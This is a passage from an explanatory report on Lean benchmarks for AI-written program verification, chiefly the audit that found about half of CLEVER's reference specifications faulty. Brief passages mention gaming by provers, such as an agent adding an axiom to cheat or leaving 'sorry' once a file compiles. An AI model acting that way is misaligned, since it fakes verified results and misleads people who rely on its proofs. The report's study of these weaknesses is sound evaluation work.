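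CoCo-Prover was 12 percent cheaper than the plain agent on the 165 theorems both proved, and 18 percent cheaper than Humanize, the strongest rival prover, on the 187 that CoCo-Prover and Humanize both proved. Yao and colleagues compare costs only on theorems both agents proved because an agent that stops early, or cheats by adding an axiom, would otherwise look cheap.

Planning helper lemmas reduced the cost and increased the number of proofs more than any other component tested. On a sample of 30 problems from three benchmarks, removing the lemma planner raised the cost by 42 percent and reduced the number of proofs from 30 to 27. Removing the router raised the cost by 40 percent and lost one proof. Automatic search without a language model saved money on VERINA and CLEVER but slightly increased the cost on AlgoVeri, where it often split a goal in ways that did not help.

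EasyProver's costs are harder to compare. Ganguly and colleagues use a relative scale to plot the time and cost of the NTP4VC tasks it resolved, so the plot does not give a price per VERINA proof. EasyProver used hundreds of agents on the hardest theorems, so those proofs were probably expensive.

Maestro also uses more tokens on harder problems. On algebra problems that Fable 5 could reliably solve alone, Maestro's median output was 113,000 tokens, compared with 96,000 for the plain agent. On problems that the plain agent had failed three times, Maestro's successful proofs took a median of 2 million tokens.

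### Whether the models had seen the answers

VERINA and CLEVER have been public since May 2025, so later models may have trained on their problems or on published proofs. Ye and colleagues examined VERINA with what Ganguly and colleagues call an n-gram overlap audit, which looks for sequences of n consecutive words or symbols that a benchmark shares with other text. Such an audit can find copied problems but may miss a reworded description or a proof with different variable names. An audit from 2025 also cannot cover the training data of models from 2026.

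Sosso and colleagues added an exploratory control with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained before CLEVER became public, so it could not have memorised CLEVER's Lean specifications. But CLEVER's tasks come from HumanEval, public since 2021, so GPT-5.1 could still have learned the algorithms from Python solutions. A lower score than a newer model's would not show that the newer model had memorised CLEVER, because GPT-5.1 may simply be weaker. To keep their agents' solutions out of future training data, Sosso and colleagues published only digital fingerprints of them. Other researchers can request the files and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has changed them.

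A memorised proof is still valid, because Lean's kernel checks the proof regardless of where it came from. A developer who just needs the program verified loses nothing if the model copied the proof. Contamination matters when someone uses a benchmark score to predict how well the model will do on a new program.

Memory alone is unlikely to explain the 2026 scores. Ye and colleagues wrote proofs for only 46 of VERINA's 189 problems, so the original benchmark contained no proofs to copy for the other 143. The agents in the Maestro experiments had no web access and wrote their own code, so any proof they remembered would also have had to fit that code. But they may have remembered solutions to similar problems, and an agent that has seen a problem before can choose code to match a proof it knows. EasyProver's lower score on AEGIS, whose theorems are newly generated, does not show whether memory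 helped on other benchmarks, because those theorems are also much harder.

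## Errors in CLEVER's reference specifications

Even a perfect prover would score badly on a benchmark whose reference specifications are wrong. CLEVER is especially vulnerable because both of the proofs it requires depend on the reference specification. Thakur and colleagues presented CLEVER as a curated benchmark without specifications that "allow vacuous solutions". In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters used Claude alone and found mistakes in about half of the reference specifications. In a later version of the study, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, they added two more agents, whose findings mostly matched Claude's.

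### How the audit worked

The three agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands, an open-source framework. Each agent attempted each task once on all 161 problems. Attempts could last up to an hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster. Sosso and colleagues corrected typos and faulty test cases as they found them, but did not change the reference specifications.

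After trying to prove that its specification was equivalent to the reference, an agent reported one of four outcomes:

- `OK`: the proof is complete.
- `FAIL`: the agent did not find a proof.
- `ISSUE`: no proof exists, because at least one specification contradicts the description or the tests.
- `MISMATCH`: no proof exists, because the specifications differ, but both are valid readings of the description.

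An agent that chose either of the last two had to give a rigorous argument, typically with a counterexample.

The first prompt contained only the task and the English description, without examples. In this run, Claude rejected the equivalence on 98 problems. It attributed 67 of these rejections to the reference, 9 to its own specification, and 22 to different readings.

For the second run, Sosso and colleagues added the benchmark's examples and tests, along with advice on the specification's form and on handling edge cases. They based this advice on the first run, so the prompt was partly fitted to CLEVER. Claude now found fault with its own specification only twice, but the mismatches rose to 31 and the faulty references to 70, and the number of successful proofs barely changed. Some of the references contradicted the added tests, which is hard to explain as a difference of interpretation.

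Only Claude received the third prompt, an instruction to give every reasonable reading of the description. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems. Only 15 of them, on 11 problems, were provably equivalent to the reference.

Sosso and colleagues then reviewed Claude's findings by hand and gave each problem a single verdict. They judged 80 references to be wrong and found a faulty helper function in one more problem. Another 13 references were sound, but none of Claude's valid specifications matched their reading of the problem. Claude matched a sound reference on 65 problems and produced nothing usable on the last two. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted the verdicts.

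### "And" where "implies" was meant

The most common error, in 15 problems, was to join a condition to a requirement with the wrong connective. Problem 49 asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, which makes sense only if p is positive. This sketch reproduces the error in simplified form:

```lean
-- the error
def modp_and (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
  0 < p ∧ f n p = 2 ^ n % p

-- what was meant
def modp_imp (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
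  0 < p → f n p = 2 ^ n % p

theorem no_program (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : ¬ ∀ n p, modp_and f n p :=
  fun h => Nat.lt_irrefl 0 (h 0 0).1
```

The first definition requires p to be positive, but p is an input, which the program doesn't choose. When p is 0, the definition requires 0 < 0, so no program can satisfy it on every input. The theorem proves this by applying the definition to n = 0 and p = 0. The second definition requires the right answer when p is positive and nothing otherwise.

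The reverse mistake makes a specification too weak. In problem 84, the answer should be a string of binary digits that represents a certain number. The reference specification states, in effect, that if the answer consists of binary digits, it represents the right number, so a program can avoid this requirement by returning other text.

Missing parentheses caused errors in 12 problems. Problem 45 asks for the area of a triangle with base `a` and height `h`. Its author probably meant something like the first of these lines, and a missing pair of parentheses gives the second:

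```lean
(a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result = a * h)
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result = a * h)
```

In Lean, `∧` binds more tightly than `→`, so everything after the first arrow in the second line applies only when `a` is 0. For a base of 3 and a height of 4, the specification accepts any value as the area.

Claude sorted the errors into types, and the table combines these into broader groups. Five problems have errors of two types, so the counts add up to 85.

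| Type of error | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition joined with the wrong connective | 15 | 110: a program that always answers "YES" passes |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | 93: a program that should change the case of letters can return its input unchanged |
| "For all" covers unsuitable values | 7 | 67: no output is acceptable for badly formatted text |
| Lean's rounding, cut-off subtraction or default values | 8 | 66: the empty string leads to the requirement 0 = 65 |
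| Other mistakes in expressing a condition in Lean | 8 | 106: a negative input requires a list of negative length |
| Wrong account of the task | 21 | 94: the reference picks the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Missing or excessive requirement, or forgotten edge case | 14 | 5: the reference adds a separator after a single element |

The first five rows list mistakes in writing Lean, which affect 48 of the 80 references. The requirement in problem 66 arises because Lean returns the letter A, whose code is 65, as the first character of an empty string. Claude's specifications rarely contained mistakes in writing Lean. Most of their errors were missing requirements or misreadings of the task.

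The list also includes problem 72, the palindrome task whose reference a constant `false` satisfies.

### Infeasible problems and ambiguous descriptions

Sosso and colleagues report that four problems are infeasible because of parts of the benchmark that a model cannot change. Problem 123 concerns the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number n becomes 3n + 1. A correctness proof would essentially have to settle the Collatz conjecture that the sequence always reaches 1. Problem 39 requires a program that returns the nth prime Fibonacci number. A program can do this for every n only if there are infinitely many such primes, which is unknown. In problem 160, the helper function for arithmetic returns no value on division by zero, and the rest of the file does not handle this case.

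Problem 32 is to find a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and the program must return a rational number. But some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no rational root. The reference specification accepts an approximate root, although the problem description never mentions approximation, and all of Claude's specifications required an exact one. The benchmark's original code was also wrong because it used Newton's method, which can cycle without converging. For x³ − 2x + 2, a starting guess of 0 leads to 1, which leads back to 0. An earlier Claude agent replaced it with bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains a root. Since a rational number can approximate any root as closely as required, the task may be very hard rather than infeasible against the reference.

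Problem 32 is also one of the 13 problems that have another defensible reading. Most of these disagreements concern unusual inputs or the form of the output. For example, Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. Claude's specification requires them in their original order, while the reference accepts any order, such as `[3, 5]` for the input `[5, -1, 3]`.

It is not always clear whether a reference specification contains an error or follows a different reading of the problem. In problem 27, a program has to swap the case of each letter in a string. The reference checks only that each output letter has the opposite case, so it accepts `Z` for `a`. Sosso and colleagues list this among the 80 errors, though elsewhere in the paper they call it an uncommon but defensible reading.

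The three groups overlap. Problem 39 also has a faulty reference, and problem 32 also has another reading. The groups together cover 95 of the 161 problems, and the other 66 have no reported defect.

### Accepted and valid specifications

A specification counts as accepted if the model proves it equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues call it valid if it is a reasonable formal version of the description, whether or not it matches the reference. They also ran the code stage in two ways, with agents proving their code correct either against the reference, as CLEVER requires, or against their own specification. The four combinations give very different numbers of end-to-end successes:

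| Agent | Code proved against reference, specification accepted | Code proved against reference, specification valid | Code proved against own specification, specification accepted | Code proved against own specification, specification valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 101 | 60 | 151 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 100 | 57 | 142 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 | 67 | 38 | 118 |

The first two columns of results are out of 161 problems, and the last two exclude the four infeasible ones. The first column follows CLEVER's own rule, under which no method solved more than one problem in 2025. Claude's 55 rises to 59 if the specifications from its third run also count.

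Proving the code against the agent's own specification makes little difference if that specification must still be equivalent to the reference to be accepted, because the proof then carries over to the reference. Counting valid specifications adds far more successes, but Claude reaches 151 only with both changes.

The 101 in the second column is less meaningful than it looks. Including the third run raises it to 102, and 34 of those successes are on problems the audit marked as faulty. In these cases, Claude wrote a reasonable specification but proved its code against a different one that is probably wrong.

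Bad references account for most of the gap between 59 and 151. Of the 78 problems whose references are sound and feasible, Claude solves 59 (76 percent) under CLEVER's rule. Most of its failures on these problems come from the ambiguous descriptions and from unfinished proofs.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The evidence that the references are wrong is strong. A counterexample is easy to check, whoever found it, and CLEVER's authors had no incentive to accept criticism of their own work. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports did not affect the final verdicts, between them reported a faulty reference in 77 of the 81 problems that Sosso and colleagues had marked as faulty, and in 8 of the other 80. GPT-5.4 raised all eight of these last complaints, five of them about references that Sosso and colleagues considered defensible readings.

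The agents used the same prompts and Lean tools, so their agreement is not fully independent. Sosso and colleagues also ran their control model, GPT-5.1, on 16 randomly chosen problems. It flagged the reference specification as faulty in 7 of the 9 problems where it was faulty and in none of the other 7, so the verdicts probably don't depend on models having seen the benchmark.

There is less evidence that Claude's own specifications are right. Claude judged them first, and Sosso and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand. The CLEVER team reviewed the verdicts on the benchmark, not Claude's specifications. A counterexample can show that the reference is wrong on one input, but Claude's specification may still be wrong on another. Claude's later attempts to prove its code correct revealed some mistakes in its specifications that the comparison with the reference had missed.

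Of Claude's 151 successes, 60 have an equivalence proof. In the other 91, the specification is counted as valid because nobody has found an error in it. Some of these may well be wrong, since more than a third of GPT-5.5's apparently correct specifications failed when Bai and colleagues gave VERINA larger test suites. The first version of the audit reported 154 successes because it counted every problem on which Claude had proved that its code met the specification it had written. The later version also requires that specification to be valid.

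### Why correctness proofs miss bad references

Correct code usually meets a specification that is too weak, so the proof doesn't show that anything is missing. The triangle program for problem 45 can return the right area, but the reference specification would also accept any other area.

Claude proved code correct against the faulty reference specification in 34 of the 81 affected problems, GPT-5.4 in 33 and Kimi in 24. While writing and verifying code, Claude reported a bad reference in only 44 of the 81. Comparing specifications revealed many more, because an equivalence proof has to show that each specification implies the other.

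Sosso and colleagues tested whether weak references were the easiest to miss. They picked out 17 problems with errors that typically weaken a specification, such as a missing requirement. Claude proved its code correct on 13 of these (76 percent), but on only 21 of the other 64 (33 percent). The pattern also held for GPT-5.4 and, less certainly, for Kimi. Sosso and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they inferred the effect of each error from its type instead of checking every problem.

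A reference specification that no program can satisfy is much easier to notice. For example, an agent that tries to verify code for the faulty version of problem 49 reaches the goal 0 < 0 and can report a contradiction.

### Other error counts for CLEVER and VERINA

Earlier checks found fewer errors in CLEVER, mainly because they looked for different things:

| Method | CLEVER | VERINA |
|---|---|---|
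| Comparison with agents' specifications, then review (Sosso and colleagues) | 80 of 161 references | not tested |
| Property-based testing of references (*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*) | 18 of 161 problems | 13 of 189, or 16 with a theorem prover |
| Refutation of correctness theorems (Li and colleagues) | 10 of 161 | 23 of 189 |
| Attempts to verify the benchmark's own code (Sosso and colleagues, preliminary study) | 17 of 49 | 6 of 189 |

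The last two methods look for false theorems, so they have the weakness just described. In the preliminary study, Sosso and colleagues could use only the 49 CLEVER entries that came with code, including six worked examples. The six errors in VERINA were two mistakes in specification logic, two bugs in the code and two missing preconditions. Claude Code proposed repairs for all 23 errors in the two benchmarks, and the Numina agent proved 20 of the repaired theorems, but these proofs do not show that the repairs match the English descriptions.

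The testing method in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* finds weak specifications by slightly changing each test's correct output, such as by flipping a truth value or deleting a list element, and checking whether the specification accepts the result. In one example, a program decides whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array. A draft specification required only that if the answer is `true`, the array has this property. The correct answer for `[1, 2, 3]` is `true`, but the draft also accepts `false`, because an implication with a false condition always holds.

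Of the 18 CLEVER problems found this way, 16 have specifications that are too weak, one has a possibly incorrect specification, and one (problem 9) has a bug in the code. Fourteen of the 18 are also on Sosso and colleagues' list of wrong references, and two are among the problems whose descriptions they consider ambiguous. Problem 30 is one of these two because its reference ignores order and so accepts several outputs for the same input.

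The audit may have missed an error in the remaining case, problem 96. Sosso and colleagues consider its reference sound because Claude proved a specification equivalent to it. But GPT-5.4 also flagged this reference, and an equivalence proof cannot reveal a weakness that both specifications share. Alternatively, the description may allow more than one output, in which case the testing method raised a false alarm.

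Even where the two studies agree that a problem is faulty, they may have found different faults. Sosso and colleagues report that no program can meet problem 49's reference specification when p is 0, whereas the testing method flagged the specification as too weak. Both can be true, on different inputs, so fixing only the first error would leave the second in place.

The testing study found 16 faulty specifications in VERINA, of which 12 were too weak and 4 were incorrect. The audit found a much higher error rate in CLEVER, but it used several agents, and nobody has audited VERINA that way.

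### The proposed repairs

Sosso and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors check new specifications with property-based testing and an agent acting as a judge. They expect these checks to catch the kind of Lean mistakes found in 48 of the references. Testing alone would probably not be enough. The published testing study flagged only 9 of those 48 problems because it used the benchmark's existing tests, which often lack the inputs that trigger them. A simple improvement would be to try 0, negative numbers, empty lists and empty strings on every specification and check whether any output is acceptable.

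Using an agent to compare specifications for all 161 problems would cost less than the annotators' 100 hours of work. Claude's proof attempts cost $2.26 each on average, so the total would be a few hundred dollars.

The second recommendation is to make descriptions more precise, for example by revising them until a language model finds only one reading. This would help with the 13 ambiguous problems, but it would also make the benchmark less like real requests, which are often vague, and so remove part of the difficulty of writing a specification. Claude's third run showed that asking a model for several readings is a poor substitute.

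Scoring should also exclude vacuous equivalences between specifications that no program can meet. When equivalence can't be proved, Sosso and colleagues suggest combining agents' judgements with property-based tests and an attempt to write verified code for the generated specification. Attempting verified code can expose a contradictory specification, but a weak one will often pass, as the reference specifications did. Agents' judgements also vary. All three agents recognised a mismatch on only 8 of the 13 ambiguous problems, so a model's score could depend on which agent judges it.

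Results from VERINA suggest that equivalence is a reasonable test when the references are good. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, generated specifications were equivalent to the reference on 150 of 188 problems, or 87 percent of the 172 whose references had no known fault. Claude's rate on CLEVER's 80 sound references was 81 percent. The methods differ, but both rates are far above Claude's 40 percent on CLEVER as a whole. Correcting the references would therefore improve CLEVER's scores more than replacing the equivalence proof.

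No fully corrected version of CLEVER seems to have appeared. Thakur and colleagues acknowledged the 18 problems from the testing study but had not released fixes when it came out in April 2026. Sosso and colleagues report that the version used in their preliminary study has since been partially patched. The *CLEVER Leaderboard* did not mention a corrected version in May 2026, and in late July Thakur and colleagues' Hugging Face dataset still had the benchmark file uploaded about a year earlier. Sosso and colleagues have published their findings for each problem, so other researchers can at least report separate scores for the problems with sound references.

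## Harder Lean benchmarks after single functions

Correcting CLEVER's references would make its scores easier to interpret, but most of its programs would still be only a few lines long. Several benchmarks from 2026 use harder tasks based on translated Rust programs, ordinary Python code or large Lean projects. Some still require the model to write a specification, while others provide one and make only the proof harder.

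### AEGIS and programs translated from Rust

Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because EasyProver had nearly exhausted the existing benchmarks. The benchmark tests only the proof, and a pipeline generates everything else:

1. A coding agent solves a LeetCode problem in Rust.
2. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the solution into Lean.
3. The pipeline runs both versions on the same tests and rejects the program if either gives a wrong output. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed.
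4. Another agent reads the problem and the Lean program and writes theorem statements about the program. The pipeline removes duplicates, trivial claims and statements that do not compile.
5. EasyProver tries to prove each remaining statement or its negation, and cannot change the wording.

The translated programs are harder to verify than ordinary Lean functions because they keep the limits of machine arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no upper bound, so `omega` could prove a fact about the midpoint of a binary search in one step. In Rust, adding two 32-bit numbers fails if the sum exceeds 4,294,967,295. Aeneas makes this failure a possible result of the Lean program, as in this simplified version:

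```lean
def midpoint (lo hi : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if lo + hi < 4294967296 then some ((lo + hi) / 2) else none

theorem midpoint_ok (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo < hi) (hmax : hi < 2147483648) :
    ∃ m, midpoint lo hi = some m ∧ m < hi := by
  refine ⟨(lo + hi) / 2, ?_, by omega⟩
  simp [midpoint]
  omega
```

The proof now has to show that the addition succeeds, which requires the bound `hmax`. Without this bound the theorem is false, because the sum of two 32-bit numbers, such as 3 billion and 4 billion, may not fit in 32 bits.

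Loops and arrays add more work. Aeneas turns each loop into a Lean function that carries all the variables the loop changes, and each array write into an operation that builds a new array. One AEGIS program sorts the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. Its 67 lines of Rust become 281 lines of Lean with six loops. The theorem is only that the program succeeds and returns as many values as it received, not that it sorts them. The proof still added 307 lines, because success requires every array access in every loop to be valid. EasyProver could not even prove that a merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

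Ganguly and colleagues gave EasyProver 30 minutes for each statement in a sample of 2,000. It proved 1,054 of the 1,997 it attempted and left the rest unresolved. The success rate was 66.7 percent for problems that LeetCode rates as easy and 37.6 percent for hard ones. It also varied with the kind of statement, from 84.1 percent for edge cases to 31.0 percent for explicit contracts, which presumably combine a precondition with a full postcondition. Proving a theorem about an edge case, such as an empty list, often requires reasoning about only a small part of what the program does.

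These figures do not show how many of the 943 unresolved statements are provable. EasyProver refuted none of the 1,997 statements, which is surprising because a language model wrote them. The sample excluded statements for which random testing had found a counterexample, but some of the unresolved ones may still be false. Ganguly and colleagues also did not report results with more time.

### Why agents proved every VeriContest theorem

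*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, with specifications and proofs written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The paper tests ten models on writing specifications, code and proofs. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.5 percent of the problems but proofs for only 13.8 percent.

In October 2026 Asymptotic reported that agents had proved Lean versions of the whole VeriContest benchmark. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that the company's tool, Rust-Prover, restates each Verus specification and uses modified versions of Charon and Aeneas to translate it and the code into Lean. The release they used had 1,007 problems, which gave 1,325 theorems because some specifications needed several. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about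 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 and a total of $1,792.

One program reverses the digits of an integer. Its loop removes the last digit of `cur` and appends it to `res`, so `cur` and `res` go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. As in the proof about `sumFrom`, the agent had to find an invariant. It chose that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair leads to the expected answer. The finished proof took about 150 lines and two minutes.

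AEGIS and Rust-Prover produce similar Lean programs, so the difference in results needs another explanation:

| | AEGIS | VeriContest in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Charon and Aeneas | Modified versions of the same tools |
| Loop invariants supplied | None | None |
| Specifications | Written by an agent, with no known proof | Reviewed by experts, each with a Verus proof |
| Prover | EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 | Agents with Claude Opus 5.5 |
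| Limit per theorem | 30 minutes | Three hours and 40 official checks |
| Proved | 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 | 1,325 of 1,325 |

The most important difference between VeriContest and AEGIS is probably their specifications. Xie and colleagues had a coding agent write most of VeriContest's programs and Verus proofs. If the agent failed for 20 minutes, a person helped or took over, and they discarded the problem if another 20 minutes was not enough. Every remaining specification was therefore known to be true of its program and fairly practical to prove. Each puzzle's input limits also appear as preconditions, which can rule out overflow. AEGIS includes statements that nobody had proved before, some of which relate two runs of the same program.

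The longer time limit explains little. Nine in ten of Asymptotic's proofs took less than nine minutes, and at most about 50 took more than ten. The agents could also consult earlier accepted proofs, but a second run without them still proved every theorem. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179, at a recorded total cost of $643. The models and tools still differ from those used on AEGIS, and neither team ran its prover on the other's theorems.

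Asymptotic's result also doesn't show that Lean is an easier target than Verus. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task with up to ten attempts, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them. But Xie and colleagues had already found that repeated repair raised GPT-5.5's score from 14.5 to 48.5 percent on a sample of 200 problems. A newer model and the chance to revise probably account for most of the rise from 13.8 percent.

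There is less evidence for the accuracy of the translation than for the proofs. The benchmark's tests could fully check 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. Of another 178, Serbanuta and colleagues describe reviewing only a sample of 40, so the other 138 apparently had no individual check. They tested the translated code for 105 programs and found no differences, whereas AEGIS ran such tests for every program it kept.

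### VeriBench and its geometric mean

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests models on specifications, code and proofs. The model receives a Python file with a short description, working code and tests, and must write a Lean file with an implementation, tests, theorems and proofs. The 884 tasks include HumanEval problems, standard-library functions, security examples and programs from fields such as aerospace and medicine.

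One task, printed in *POLCA* (2026), is a function that squares a non-negative integer. An agent might write this:

```lean
def square (n : Nat) : Nat := n * n

theorem square_zero : square 0 = 0 := rfl

theorem square_spec (n : Nat) : square n = n ^ 2 := by
  simp [square, Nat.pow_two]
```

If the agent stated only `square_zero`, the file would still compile and contain a complete proof, but it would say almost nothing about the function. Miranda and colleagues therefore multiply three factors and take the cube root:

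S = (c · p · t)^(1/3)

Here c is 1 if the file compiles and 0 otherwise, p is the share of its theorems that the agent proved, and t measures how well those theorems match the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the match three times from 0 to 10, and t is the median divided by 10.

A file that compiles and proves only irrelevant theorems might have factors of 1, 1 and 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.67, while the geometric mean gives 0. The table shows the averages for four systems:

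| System | Compiles (c) | Theorems proved (p) | Match with reference (t) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without tools | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.103 |

For Codex, the product is 1 × 0.237 × 0.102 = 0.0242, and its cube root is 0.289. If Codex had proved everything it stated, its score would be 0.47. If its theorems had matched the reference perfectly and its proof rate had stayed the same, the score would be 0.62. The poor match therefore lowers its score more than the missing proofs do.

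The published scores are less strict than the formula suggests, because Miranda and colleagues average each factor over all tasks before taking the root. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks, with factors of 1, 1 and 0 on the first and 1, 0 and 1 on the second. It scores 0 on each task, but the averaged factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which give an overall score of 0.63.

Miranda and colleagues also report a five-factor score, which adds whether the reference code passes its tests and what share of the reference theorems have complete proofs. Codex's score rises to 0.417, even though its output is the same. Only about 57 percent of the reference theorems have complete proofs, so some of the others could be false.

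Access to Lean helped Claude Code produce files that compile, but its theorems matched the reference no better than those from a single call. Claude Code also left most of its theorems unproved, while about 91 percent of the theorems in the single-call files that compiled had proofs. The rules allow `sorry` in place of a proof, so an agent can stop once the file compiles.

Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard as proving them. The low match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the agents don't know which properties the reference covers. An agent could state true and useful theorems and still get a low rating for choosing different ones. The ratings are also uncertain. A different language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings but a rank correlation of only about 0.38, and nobody compared the Sonnet judge's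 ratings with human ones.

These scores come from 176 reference files, not all 884 tasks, and from models that are no longer the strongest. A related benchmark, *VeriBench-FTP*, tests only proofs, using 857 theorems from 140 problems. The small prover Goedel-Prover-V2 8B proved 39.6 percent of the theorems within 32 attempts.

### Real property-based tests as theorems

*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,413 property-based tests from 497 Python repositories, in which programmers had already stated in code what some of their functions should do. Agents turned 2,623 of these tests into 9,415 Lean samples, often several versions of the same test. Each sample's Lean file contains the translated function and a median of six theorems, and the model has to prove or disprove them all. FVSpec therefore tests only proofs, like miniCodeProps, but its properties come from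 working software.

The original programs often use databases, files or clocks, which have no direct equivalent in Lean. The agents represented these as axioms that name an operation without defining how it works, so a proof has to hold however that operation behaves. A checker therefore has to distinguish the task's axioms from any the model adds. Dougherty and colleagues record added axioms but do not automatically reject proofs that use them.

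Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70 percent of 100 easy samples and 49 percent of 100 hard ones. The easy and hard labels come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which predicted whether an agent could finish each task and was correct about 70 percent of the time.

Solving a sample may show little about the original program. In 41 percent of the samples, the translation has only a placeholder for the function, so a proof establishes nothing about the real code. Other translations change the property. One test concerns a collection of public alerts in which a new alert replaces any earlier one with the same reference. The Lean version is a list that keeps every alert, even when two share a reference, and the theorem to prove is that adding alerts one by one gives back the same list.

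This mistranslation scored 0.75 for faithfulness, above the median of 0.65. The score compares features such as parameters and assertions, not meaning. It also gives full marks for covering a test's dependencies when the pipeline found none, as happened in about 40 percent of the samples. FVSpec avoids invented specifications, but an agent can still mistranslate what the programmer intended.

### Shared specifications in Lean4Commit0

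Functions in a software library often work on the same data, so a specification may have to describe several of them together. Li and colleagues built Lean4Commit0, the third benchmark in their P³ experiments, around such specifications. Each of its 108 tasks is based on an open-source library in Python, Rust, C, C++ or Java. Together, the tasks have 511 functions to write and 519 theorems to prove. Models receive the specifications and are tested on writing the code and proofs.

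One task is based on Fabric, a Python library for running commands on remote computers. Its configuration can hold several values for the same setting, and values with a higher level take precedence. This theorem is a simplified version of one requirement:

```lean
theorem get_higher (k v w : String) (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo < hi) :
    ((Config.empty.set lo k v).set hi k w).get k = some w := by sorry
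```

If the default timeout is 10 seconds and a user sets it to 30 at a higher level, looking up the timeout must return 30. The model has to write `set` and `get` so that they work together. A change that simplifies the proof for one can break a theorem about the other.

This requirement alone does not enforce the levels. A `set` function that ignores them and always replaces the old value would satisfy it, because the higher value comes last. The specification also needs a theorem for the opposite order, where the higher value comes first and must be kept. Li and colleagues check for such gaps by changing the original program's behaviour and testing whether the specification rejects the altered version. They also confirm that the specification accepts the original behaviour, and have a language model look for trivial or irrelevant theorems.

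With each of the four models tested, P³ solved at least five more libraries than either agent that did not plan the code and proof together.

### Long contexts in VeriSoftBench

A proof in a large project may depend on definitions and lemmas from many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, programming languages and cryptographic protocols. It keeps the original definitions, and the model writes only the proof. The benchmark includes only theorems that use at least one definition from their own project, and excludes any that a standard tactic could prove alone.

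For example, one project defines a small programming language and gives two definitions of running a program. One relates the starting state directly to the final state, and the other proceeds one step at a time. The theorem is that whenever the first definition gives a final state, the second can reach it. Mathlib doesn't cover this language, so the prover needs the project's own rules for each kind of command.

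Xin and colleagues tested two kinds of context. The curated context contains the definitions and lemmas that the known proof uses, and the full context also includes the rest of the project. The general-purpose models made eight attempts at each proof, with up to three rounds of repair:

| Model | Curated context | Full project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
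| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Having to pick out the relevant lemmas made the task harder, but it was not the main difficulty. Gemini failed on 59 percent of the theorems even when it was given the relevant lemmas. Proofs were also less likely to succeed when they relied on a long chain of dependent definitions.

The full-project results probably overstate how well these models would do on their own. Two of the projects average almost 3 million tokens, far more than the models could read at once. For projects that did not fit, Xin and colleagues included all of the curated context first, which a developer without a finished proof could not do, and then filled the remaining space with other material.

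Harmonic's Aristotle proved 69 of 100 theorems in a separate test, compared with 65 for Gemini. Both systems could see the earlier lemmas in the same file, including those used by the known proof, so these scores are weak evidence of how they would perform on the full benchmark. All the VeriSoftBench results come from early 2026, before the agents that solved nearly all of VERINA. A coding agent that can search the project may do much better.

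### Which benchmarks test the writing of a specification

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Where the specifications or references come from |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Proof | A language model |
| VeriContest, in Verus | All three parts, separately or together | Experts and a coding agent |
| VeriContest, in Lean | Proof | The Verus specifications, restated |
| VeriBench | All three parts | A language model's drafts, edited by people |
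| FVSpec | Proof | Programmers' tests, translated by agents |
| Lean4Commit0 | Code and proof | The behaviour of existing libraries |
| VeriSoftBench | Proof | Existing Lean projects |

Only VeriBench and the original VeriContest test specification writing, and VeriContest uses Verus, not Lean. AEGIS also has an agent write specifications but does not score how well they describe the puzzle. Ganguly and colleagues suggest rewarding that agent when a statement meant to be true turns out to be provable. This would favour true statements, including weak ones such as that a sorting program preserves length.

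VeriContest's reference specifications have been checked better than CLEVER's. Each has a Verus proof for code that the puzzle website accepts, so every valid input has an output that satisfies the specification. Xie and colleagues also tested the specifications on wrong outputs to find any that were too weak, and found 60 that needed correction. For example, one puzzle asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if it is absent, but the original specification also accepted -9 and -8.

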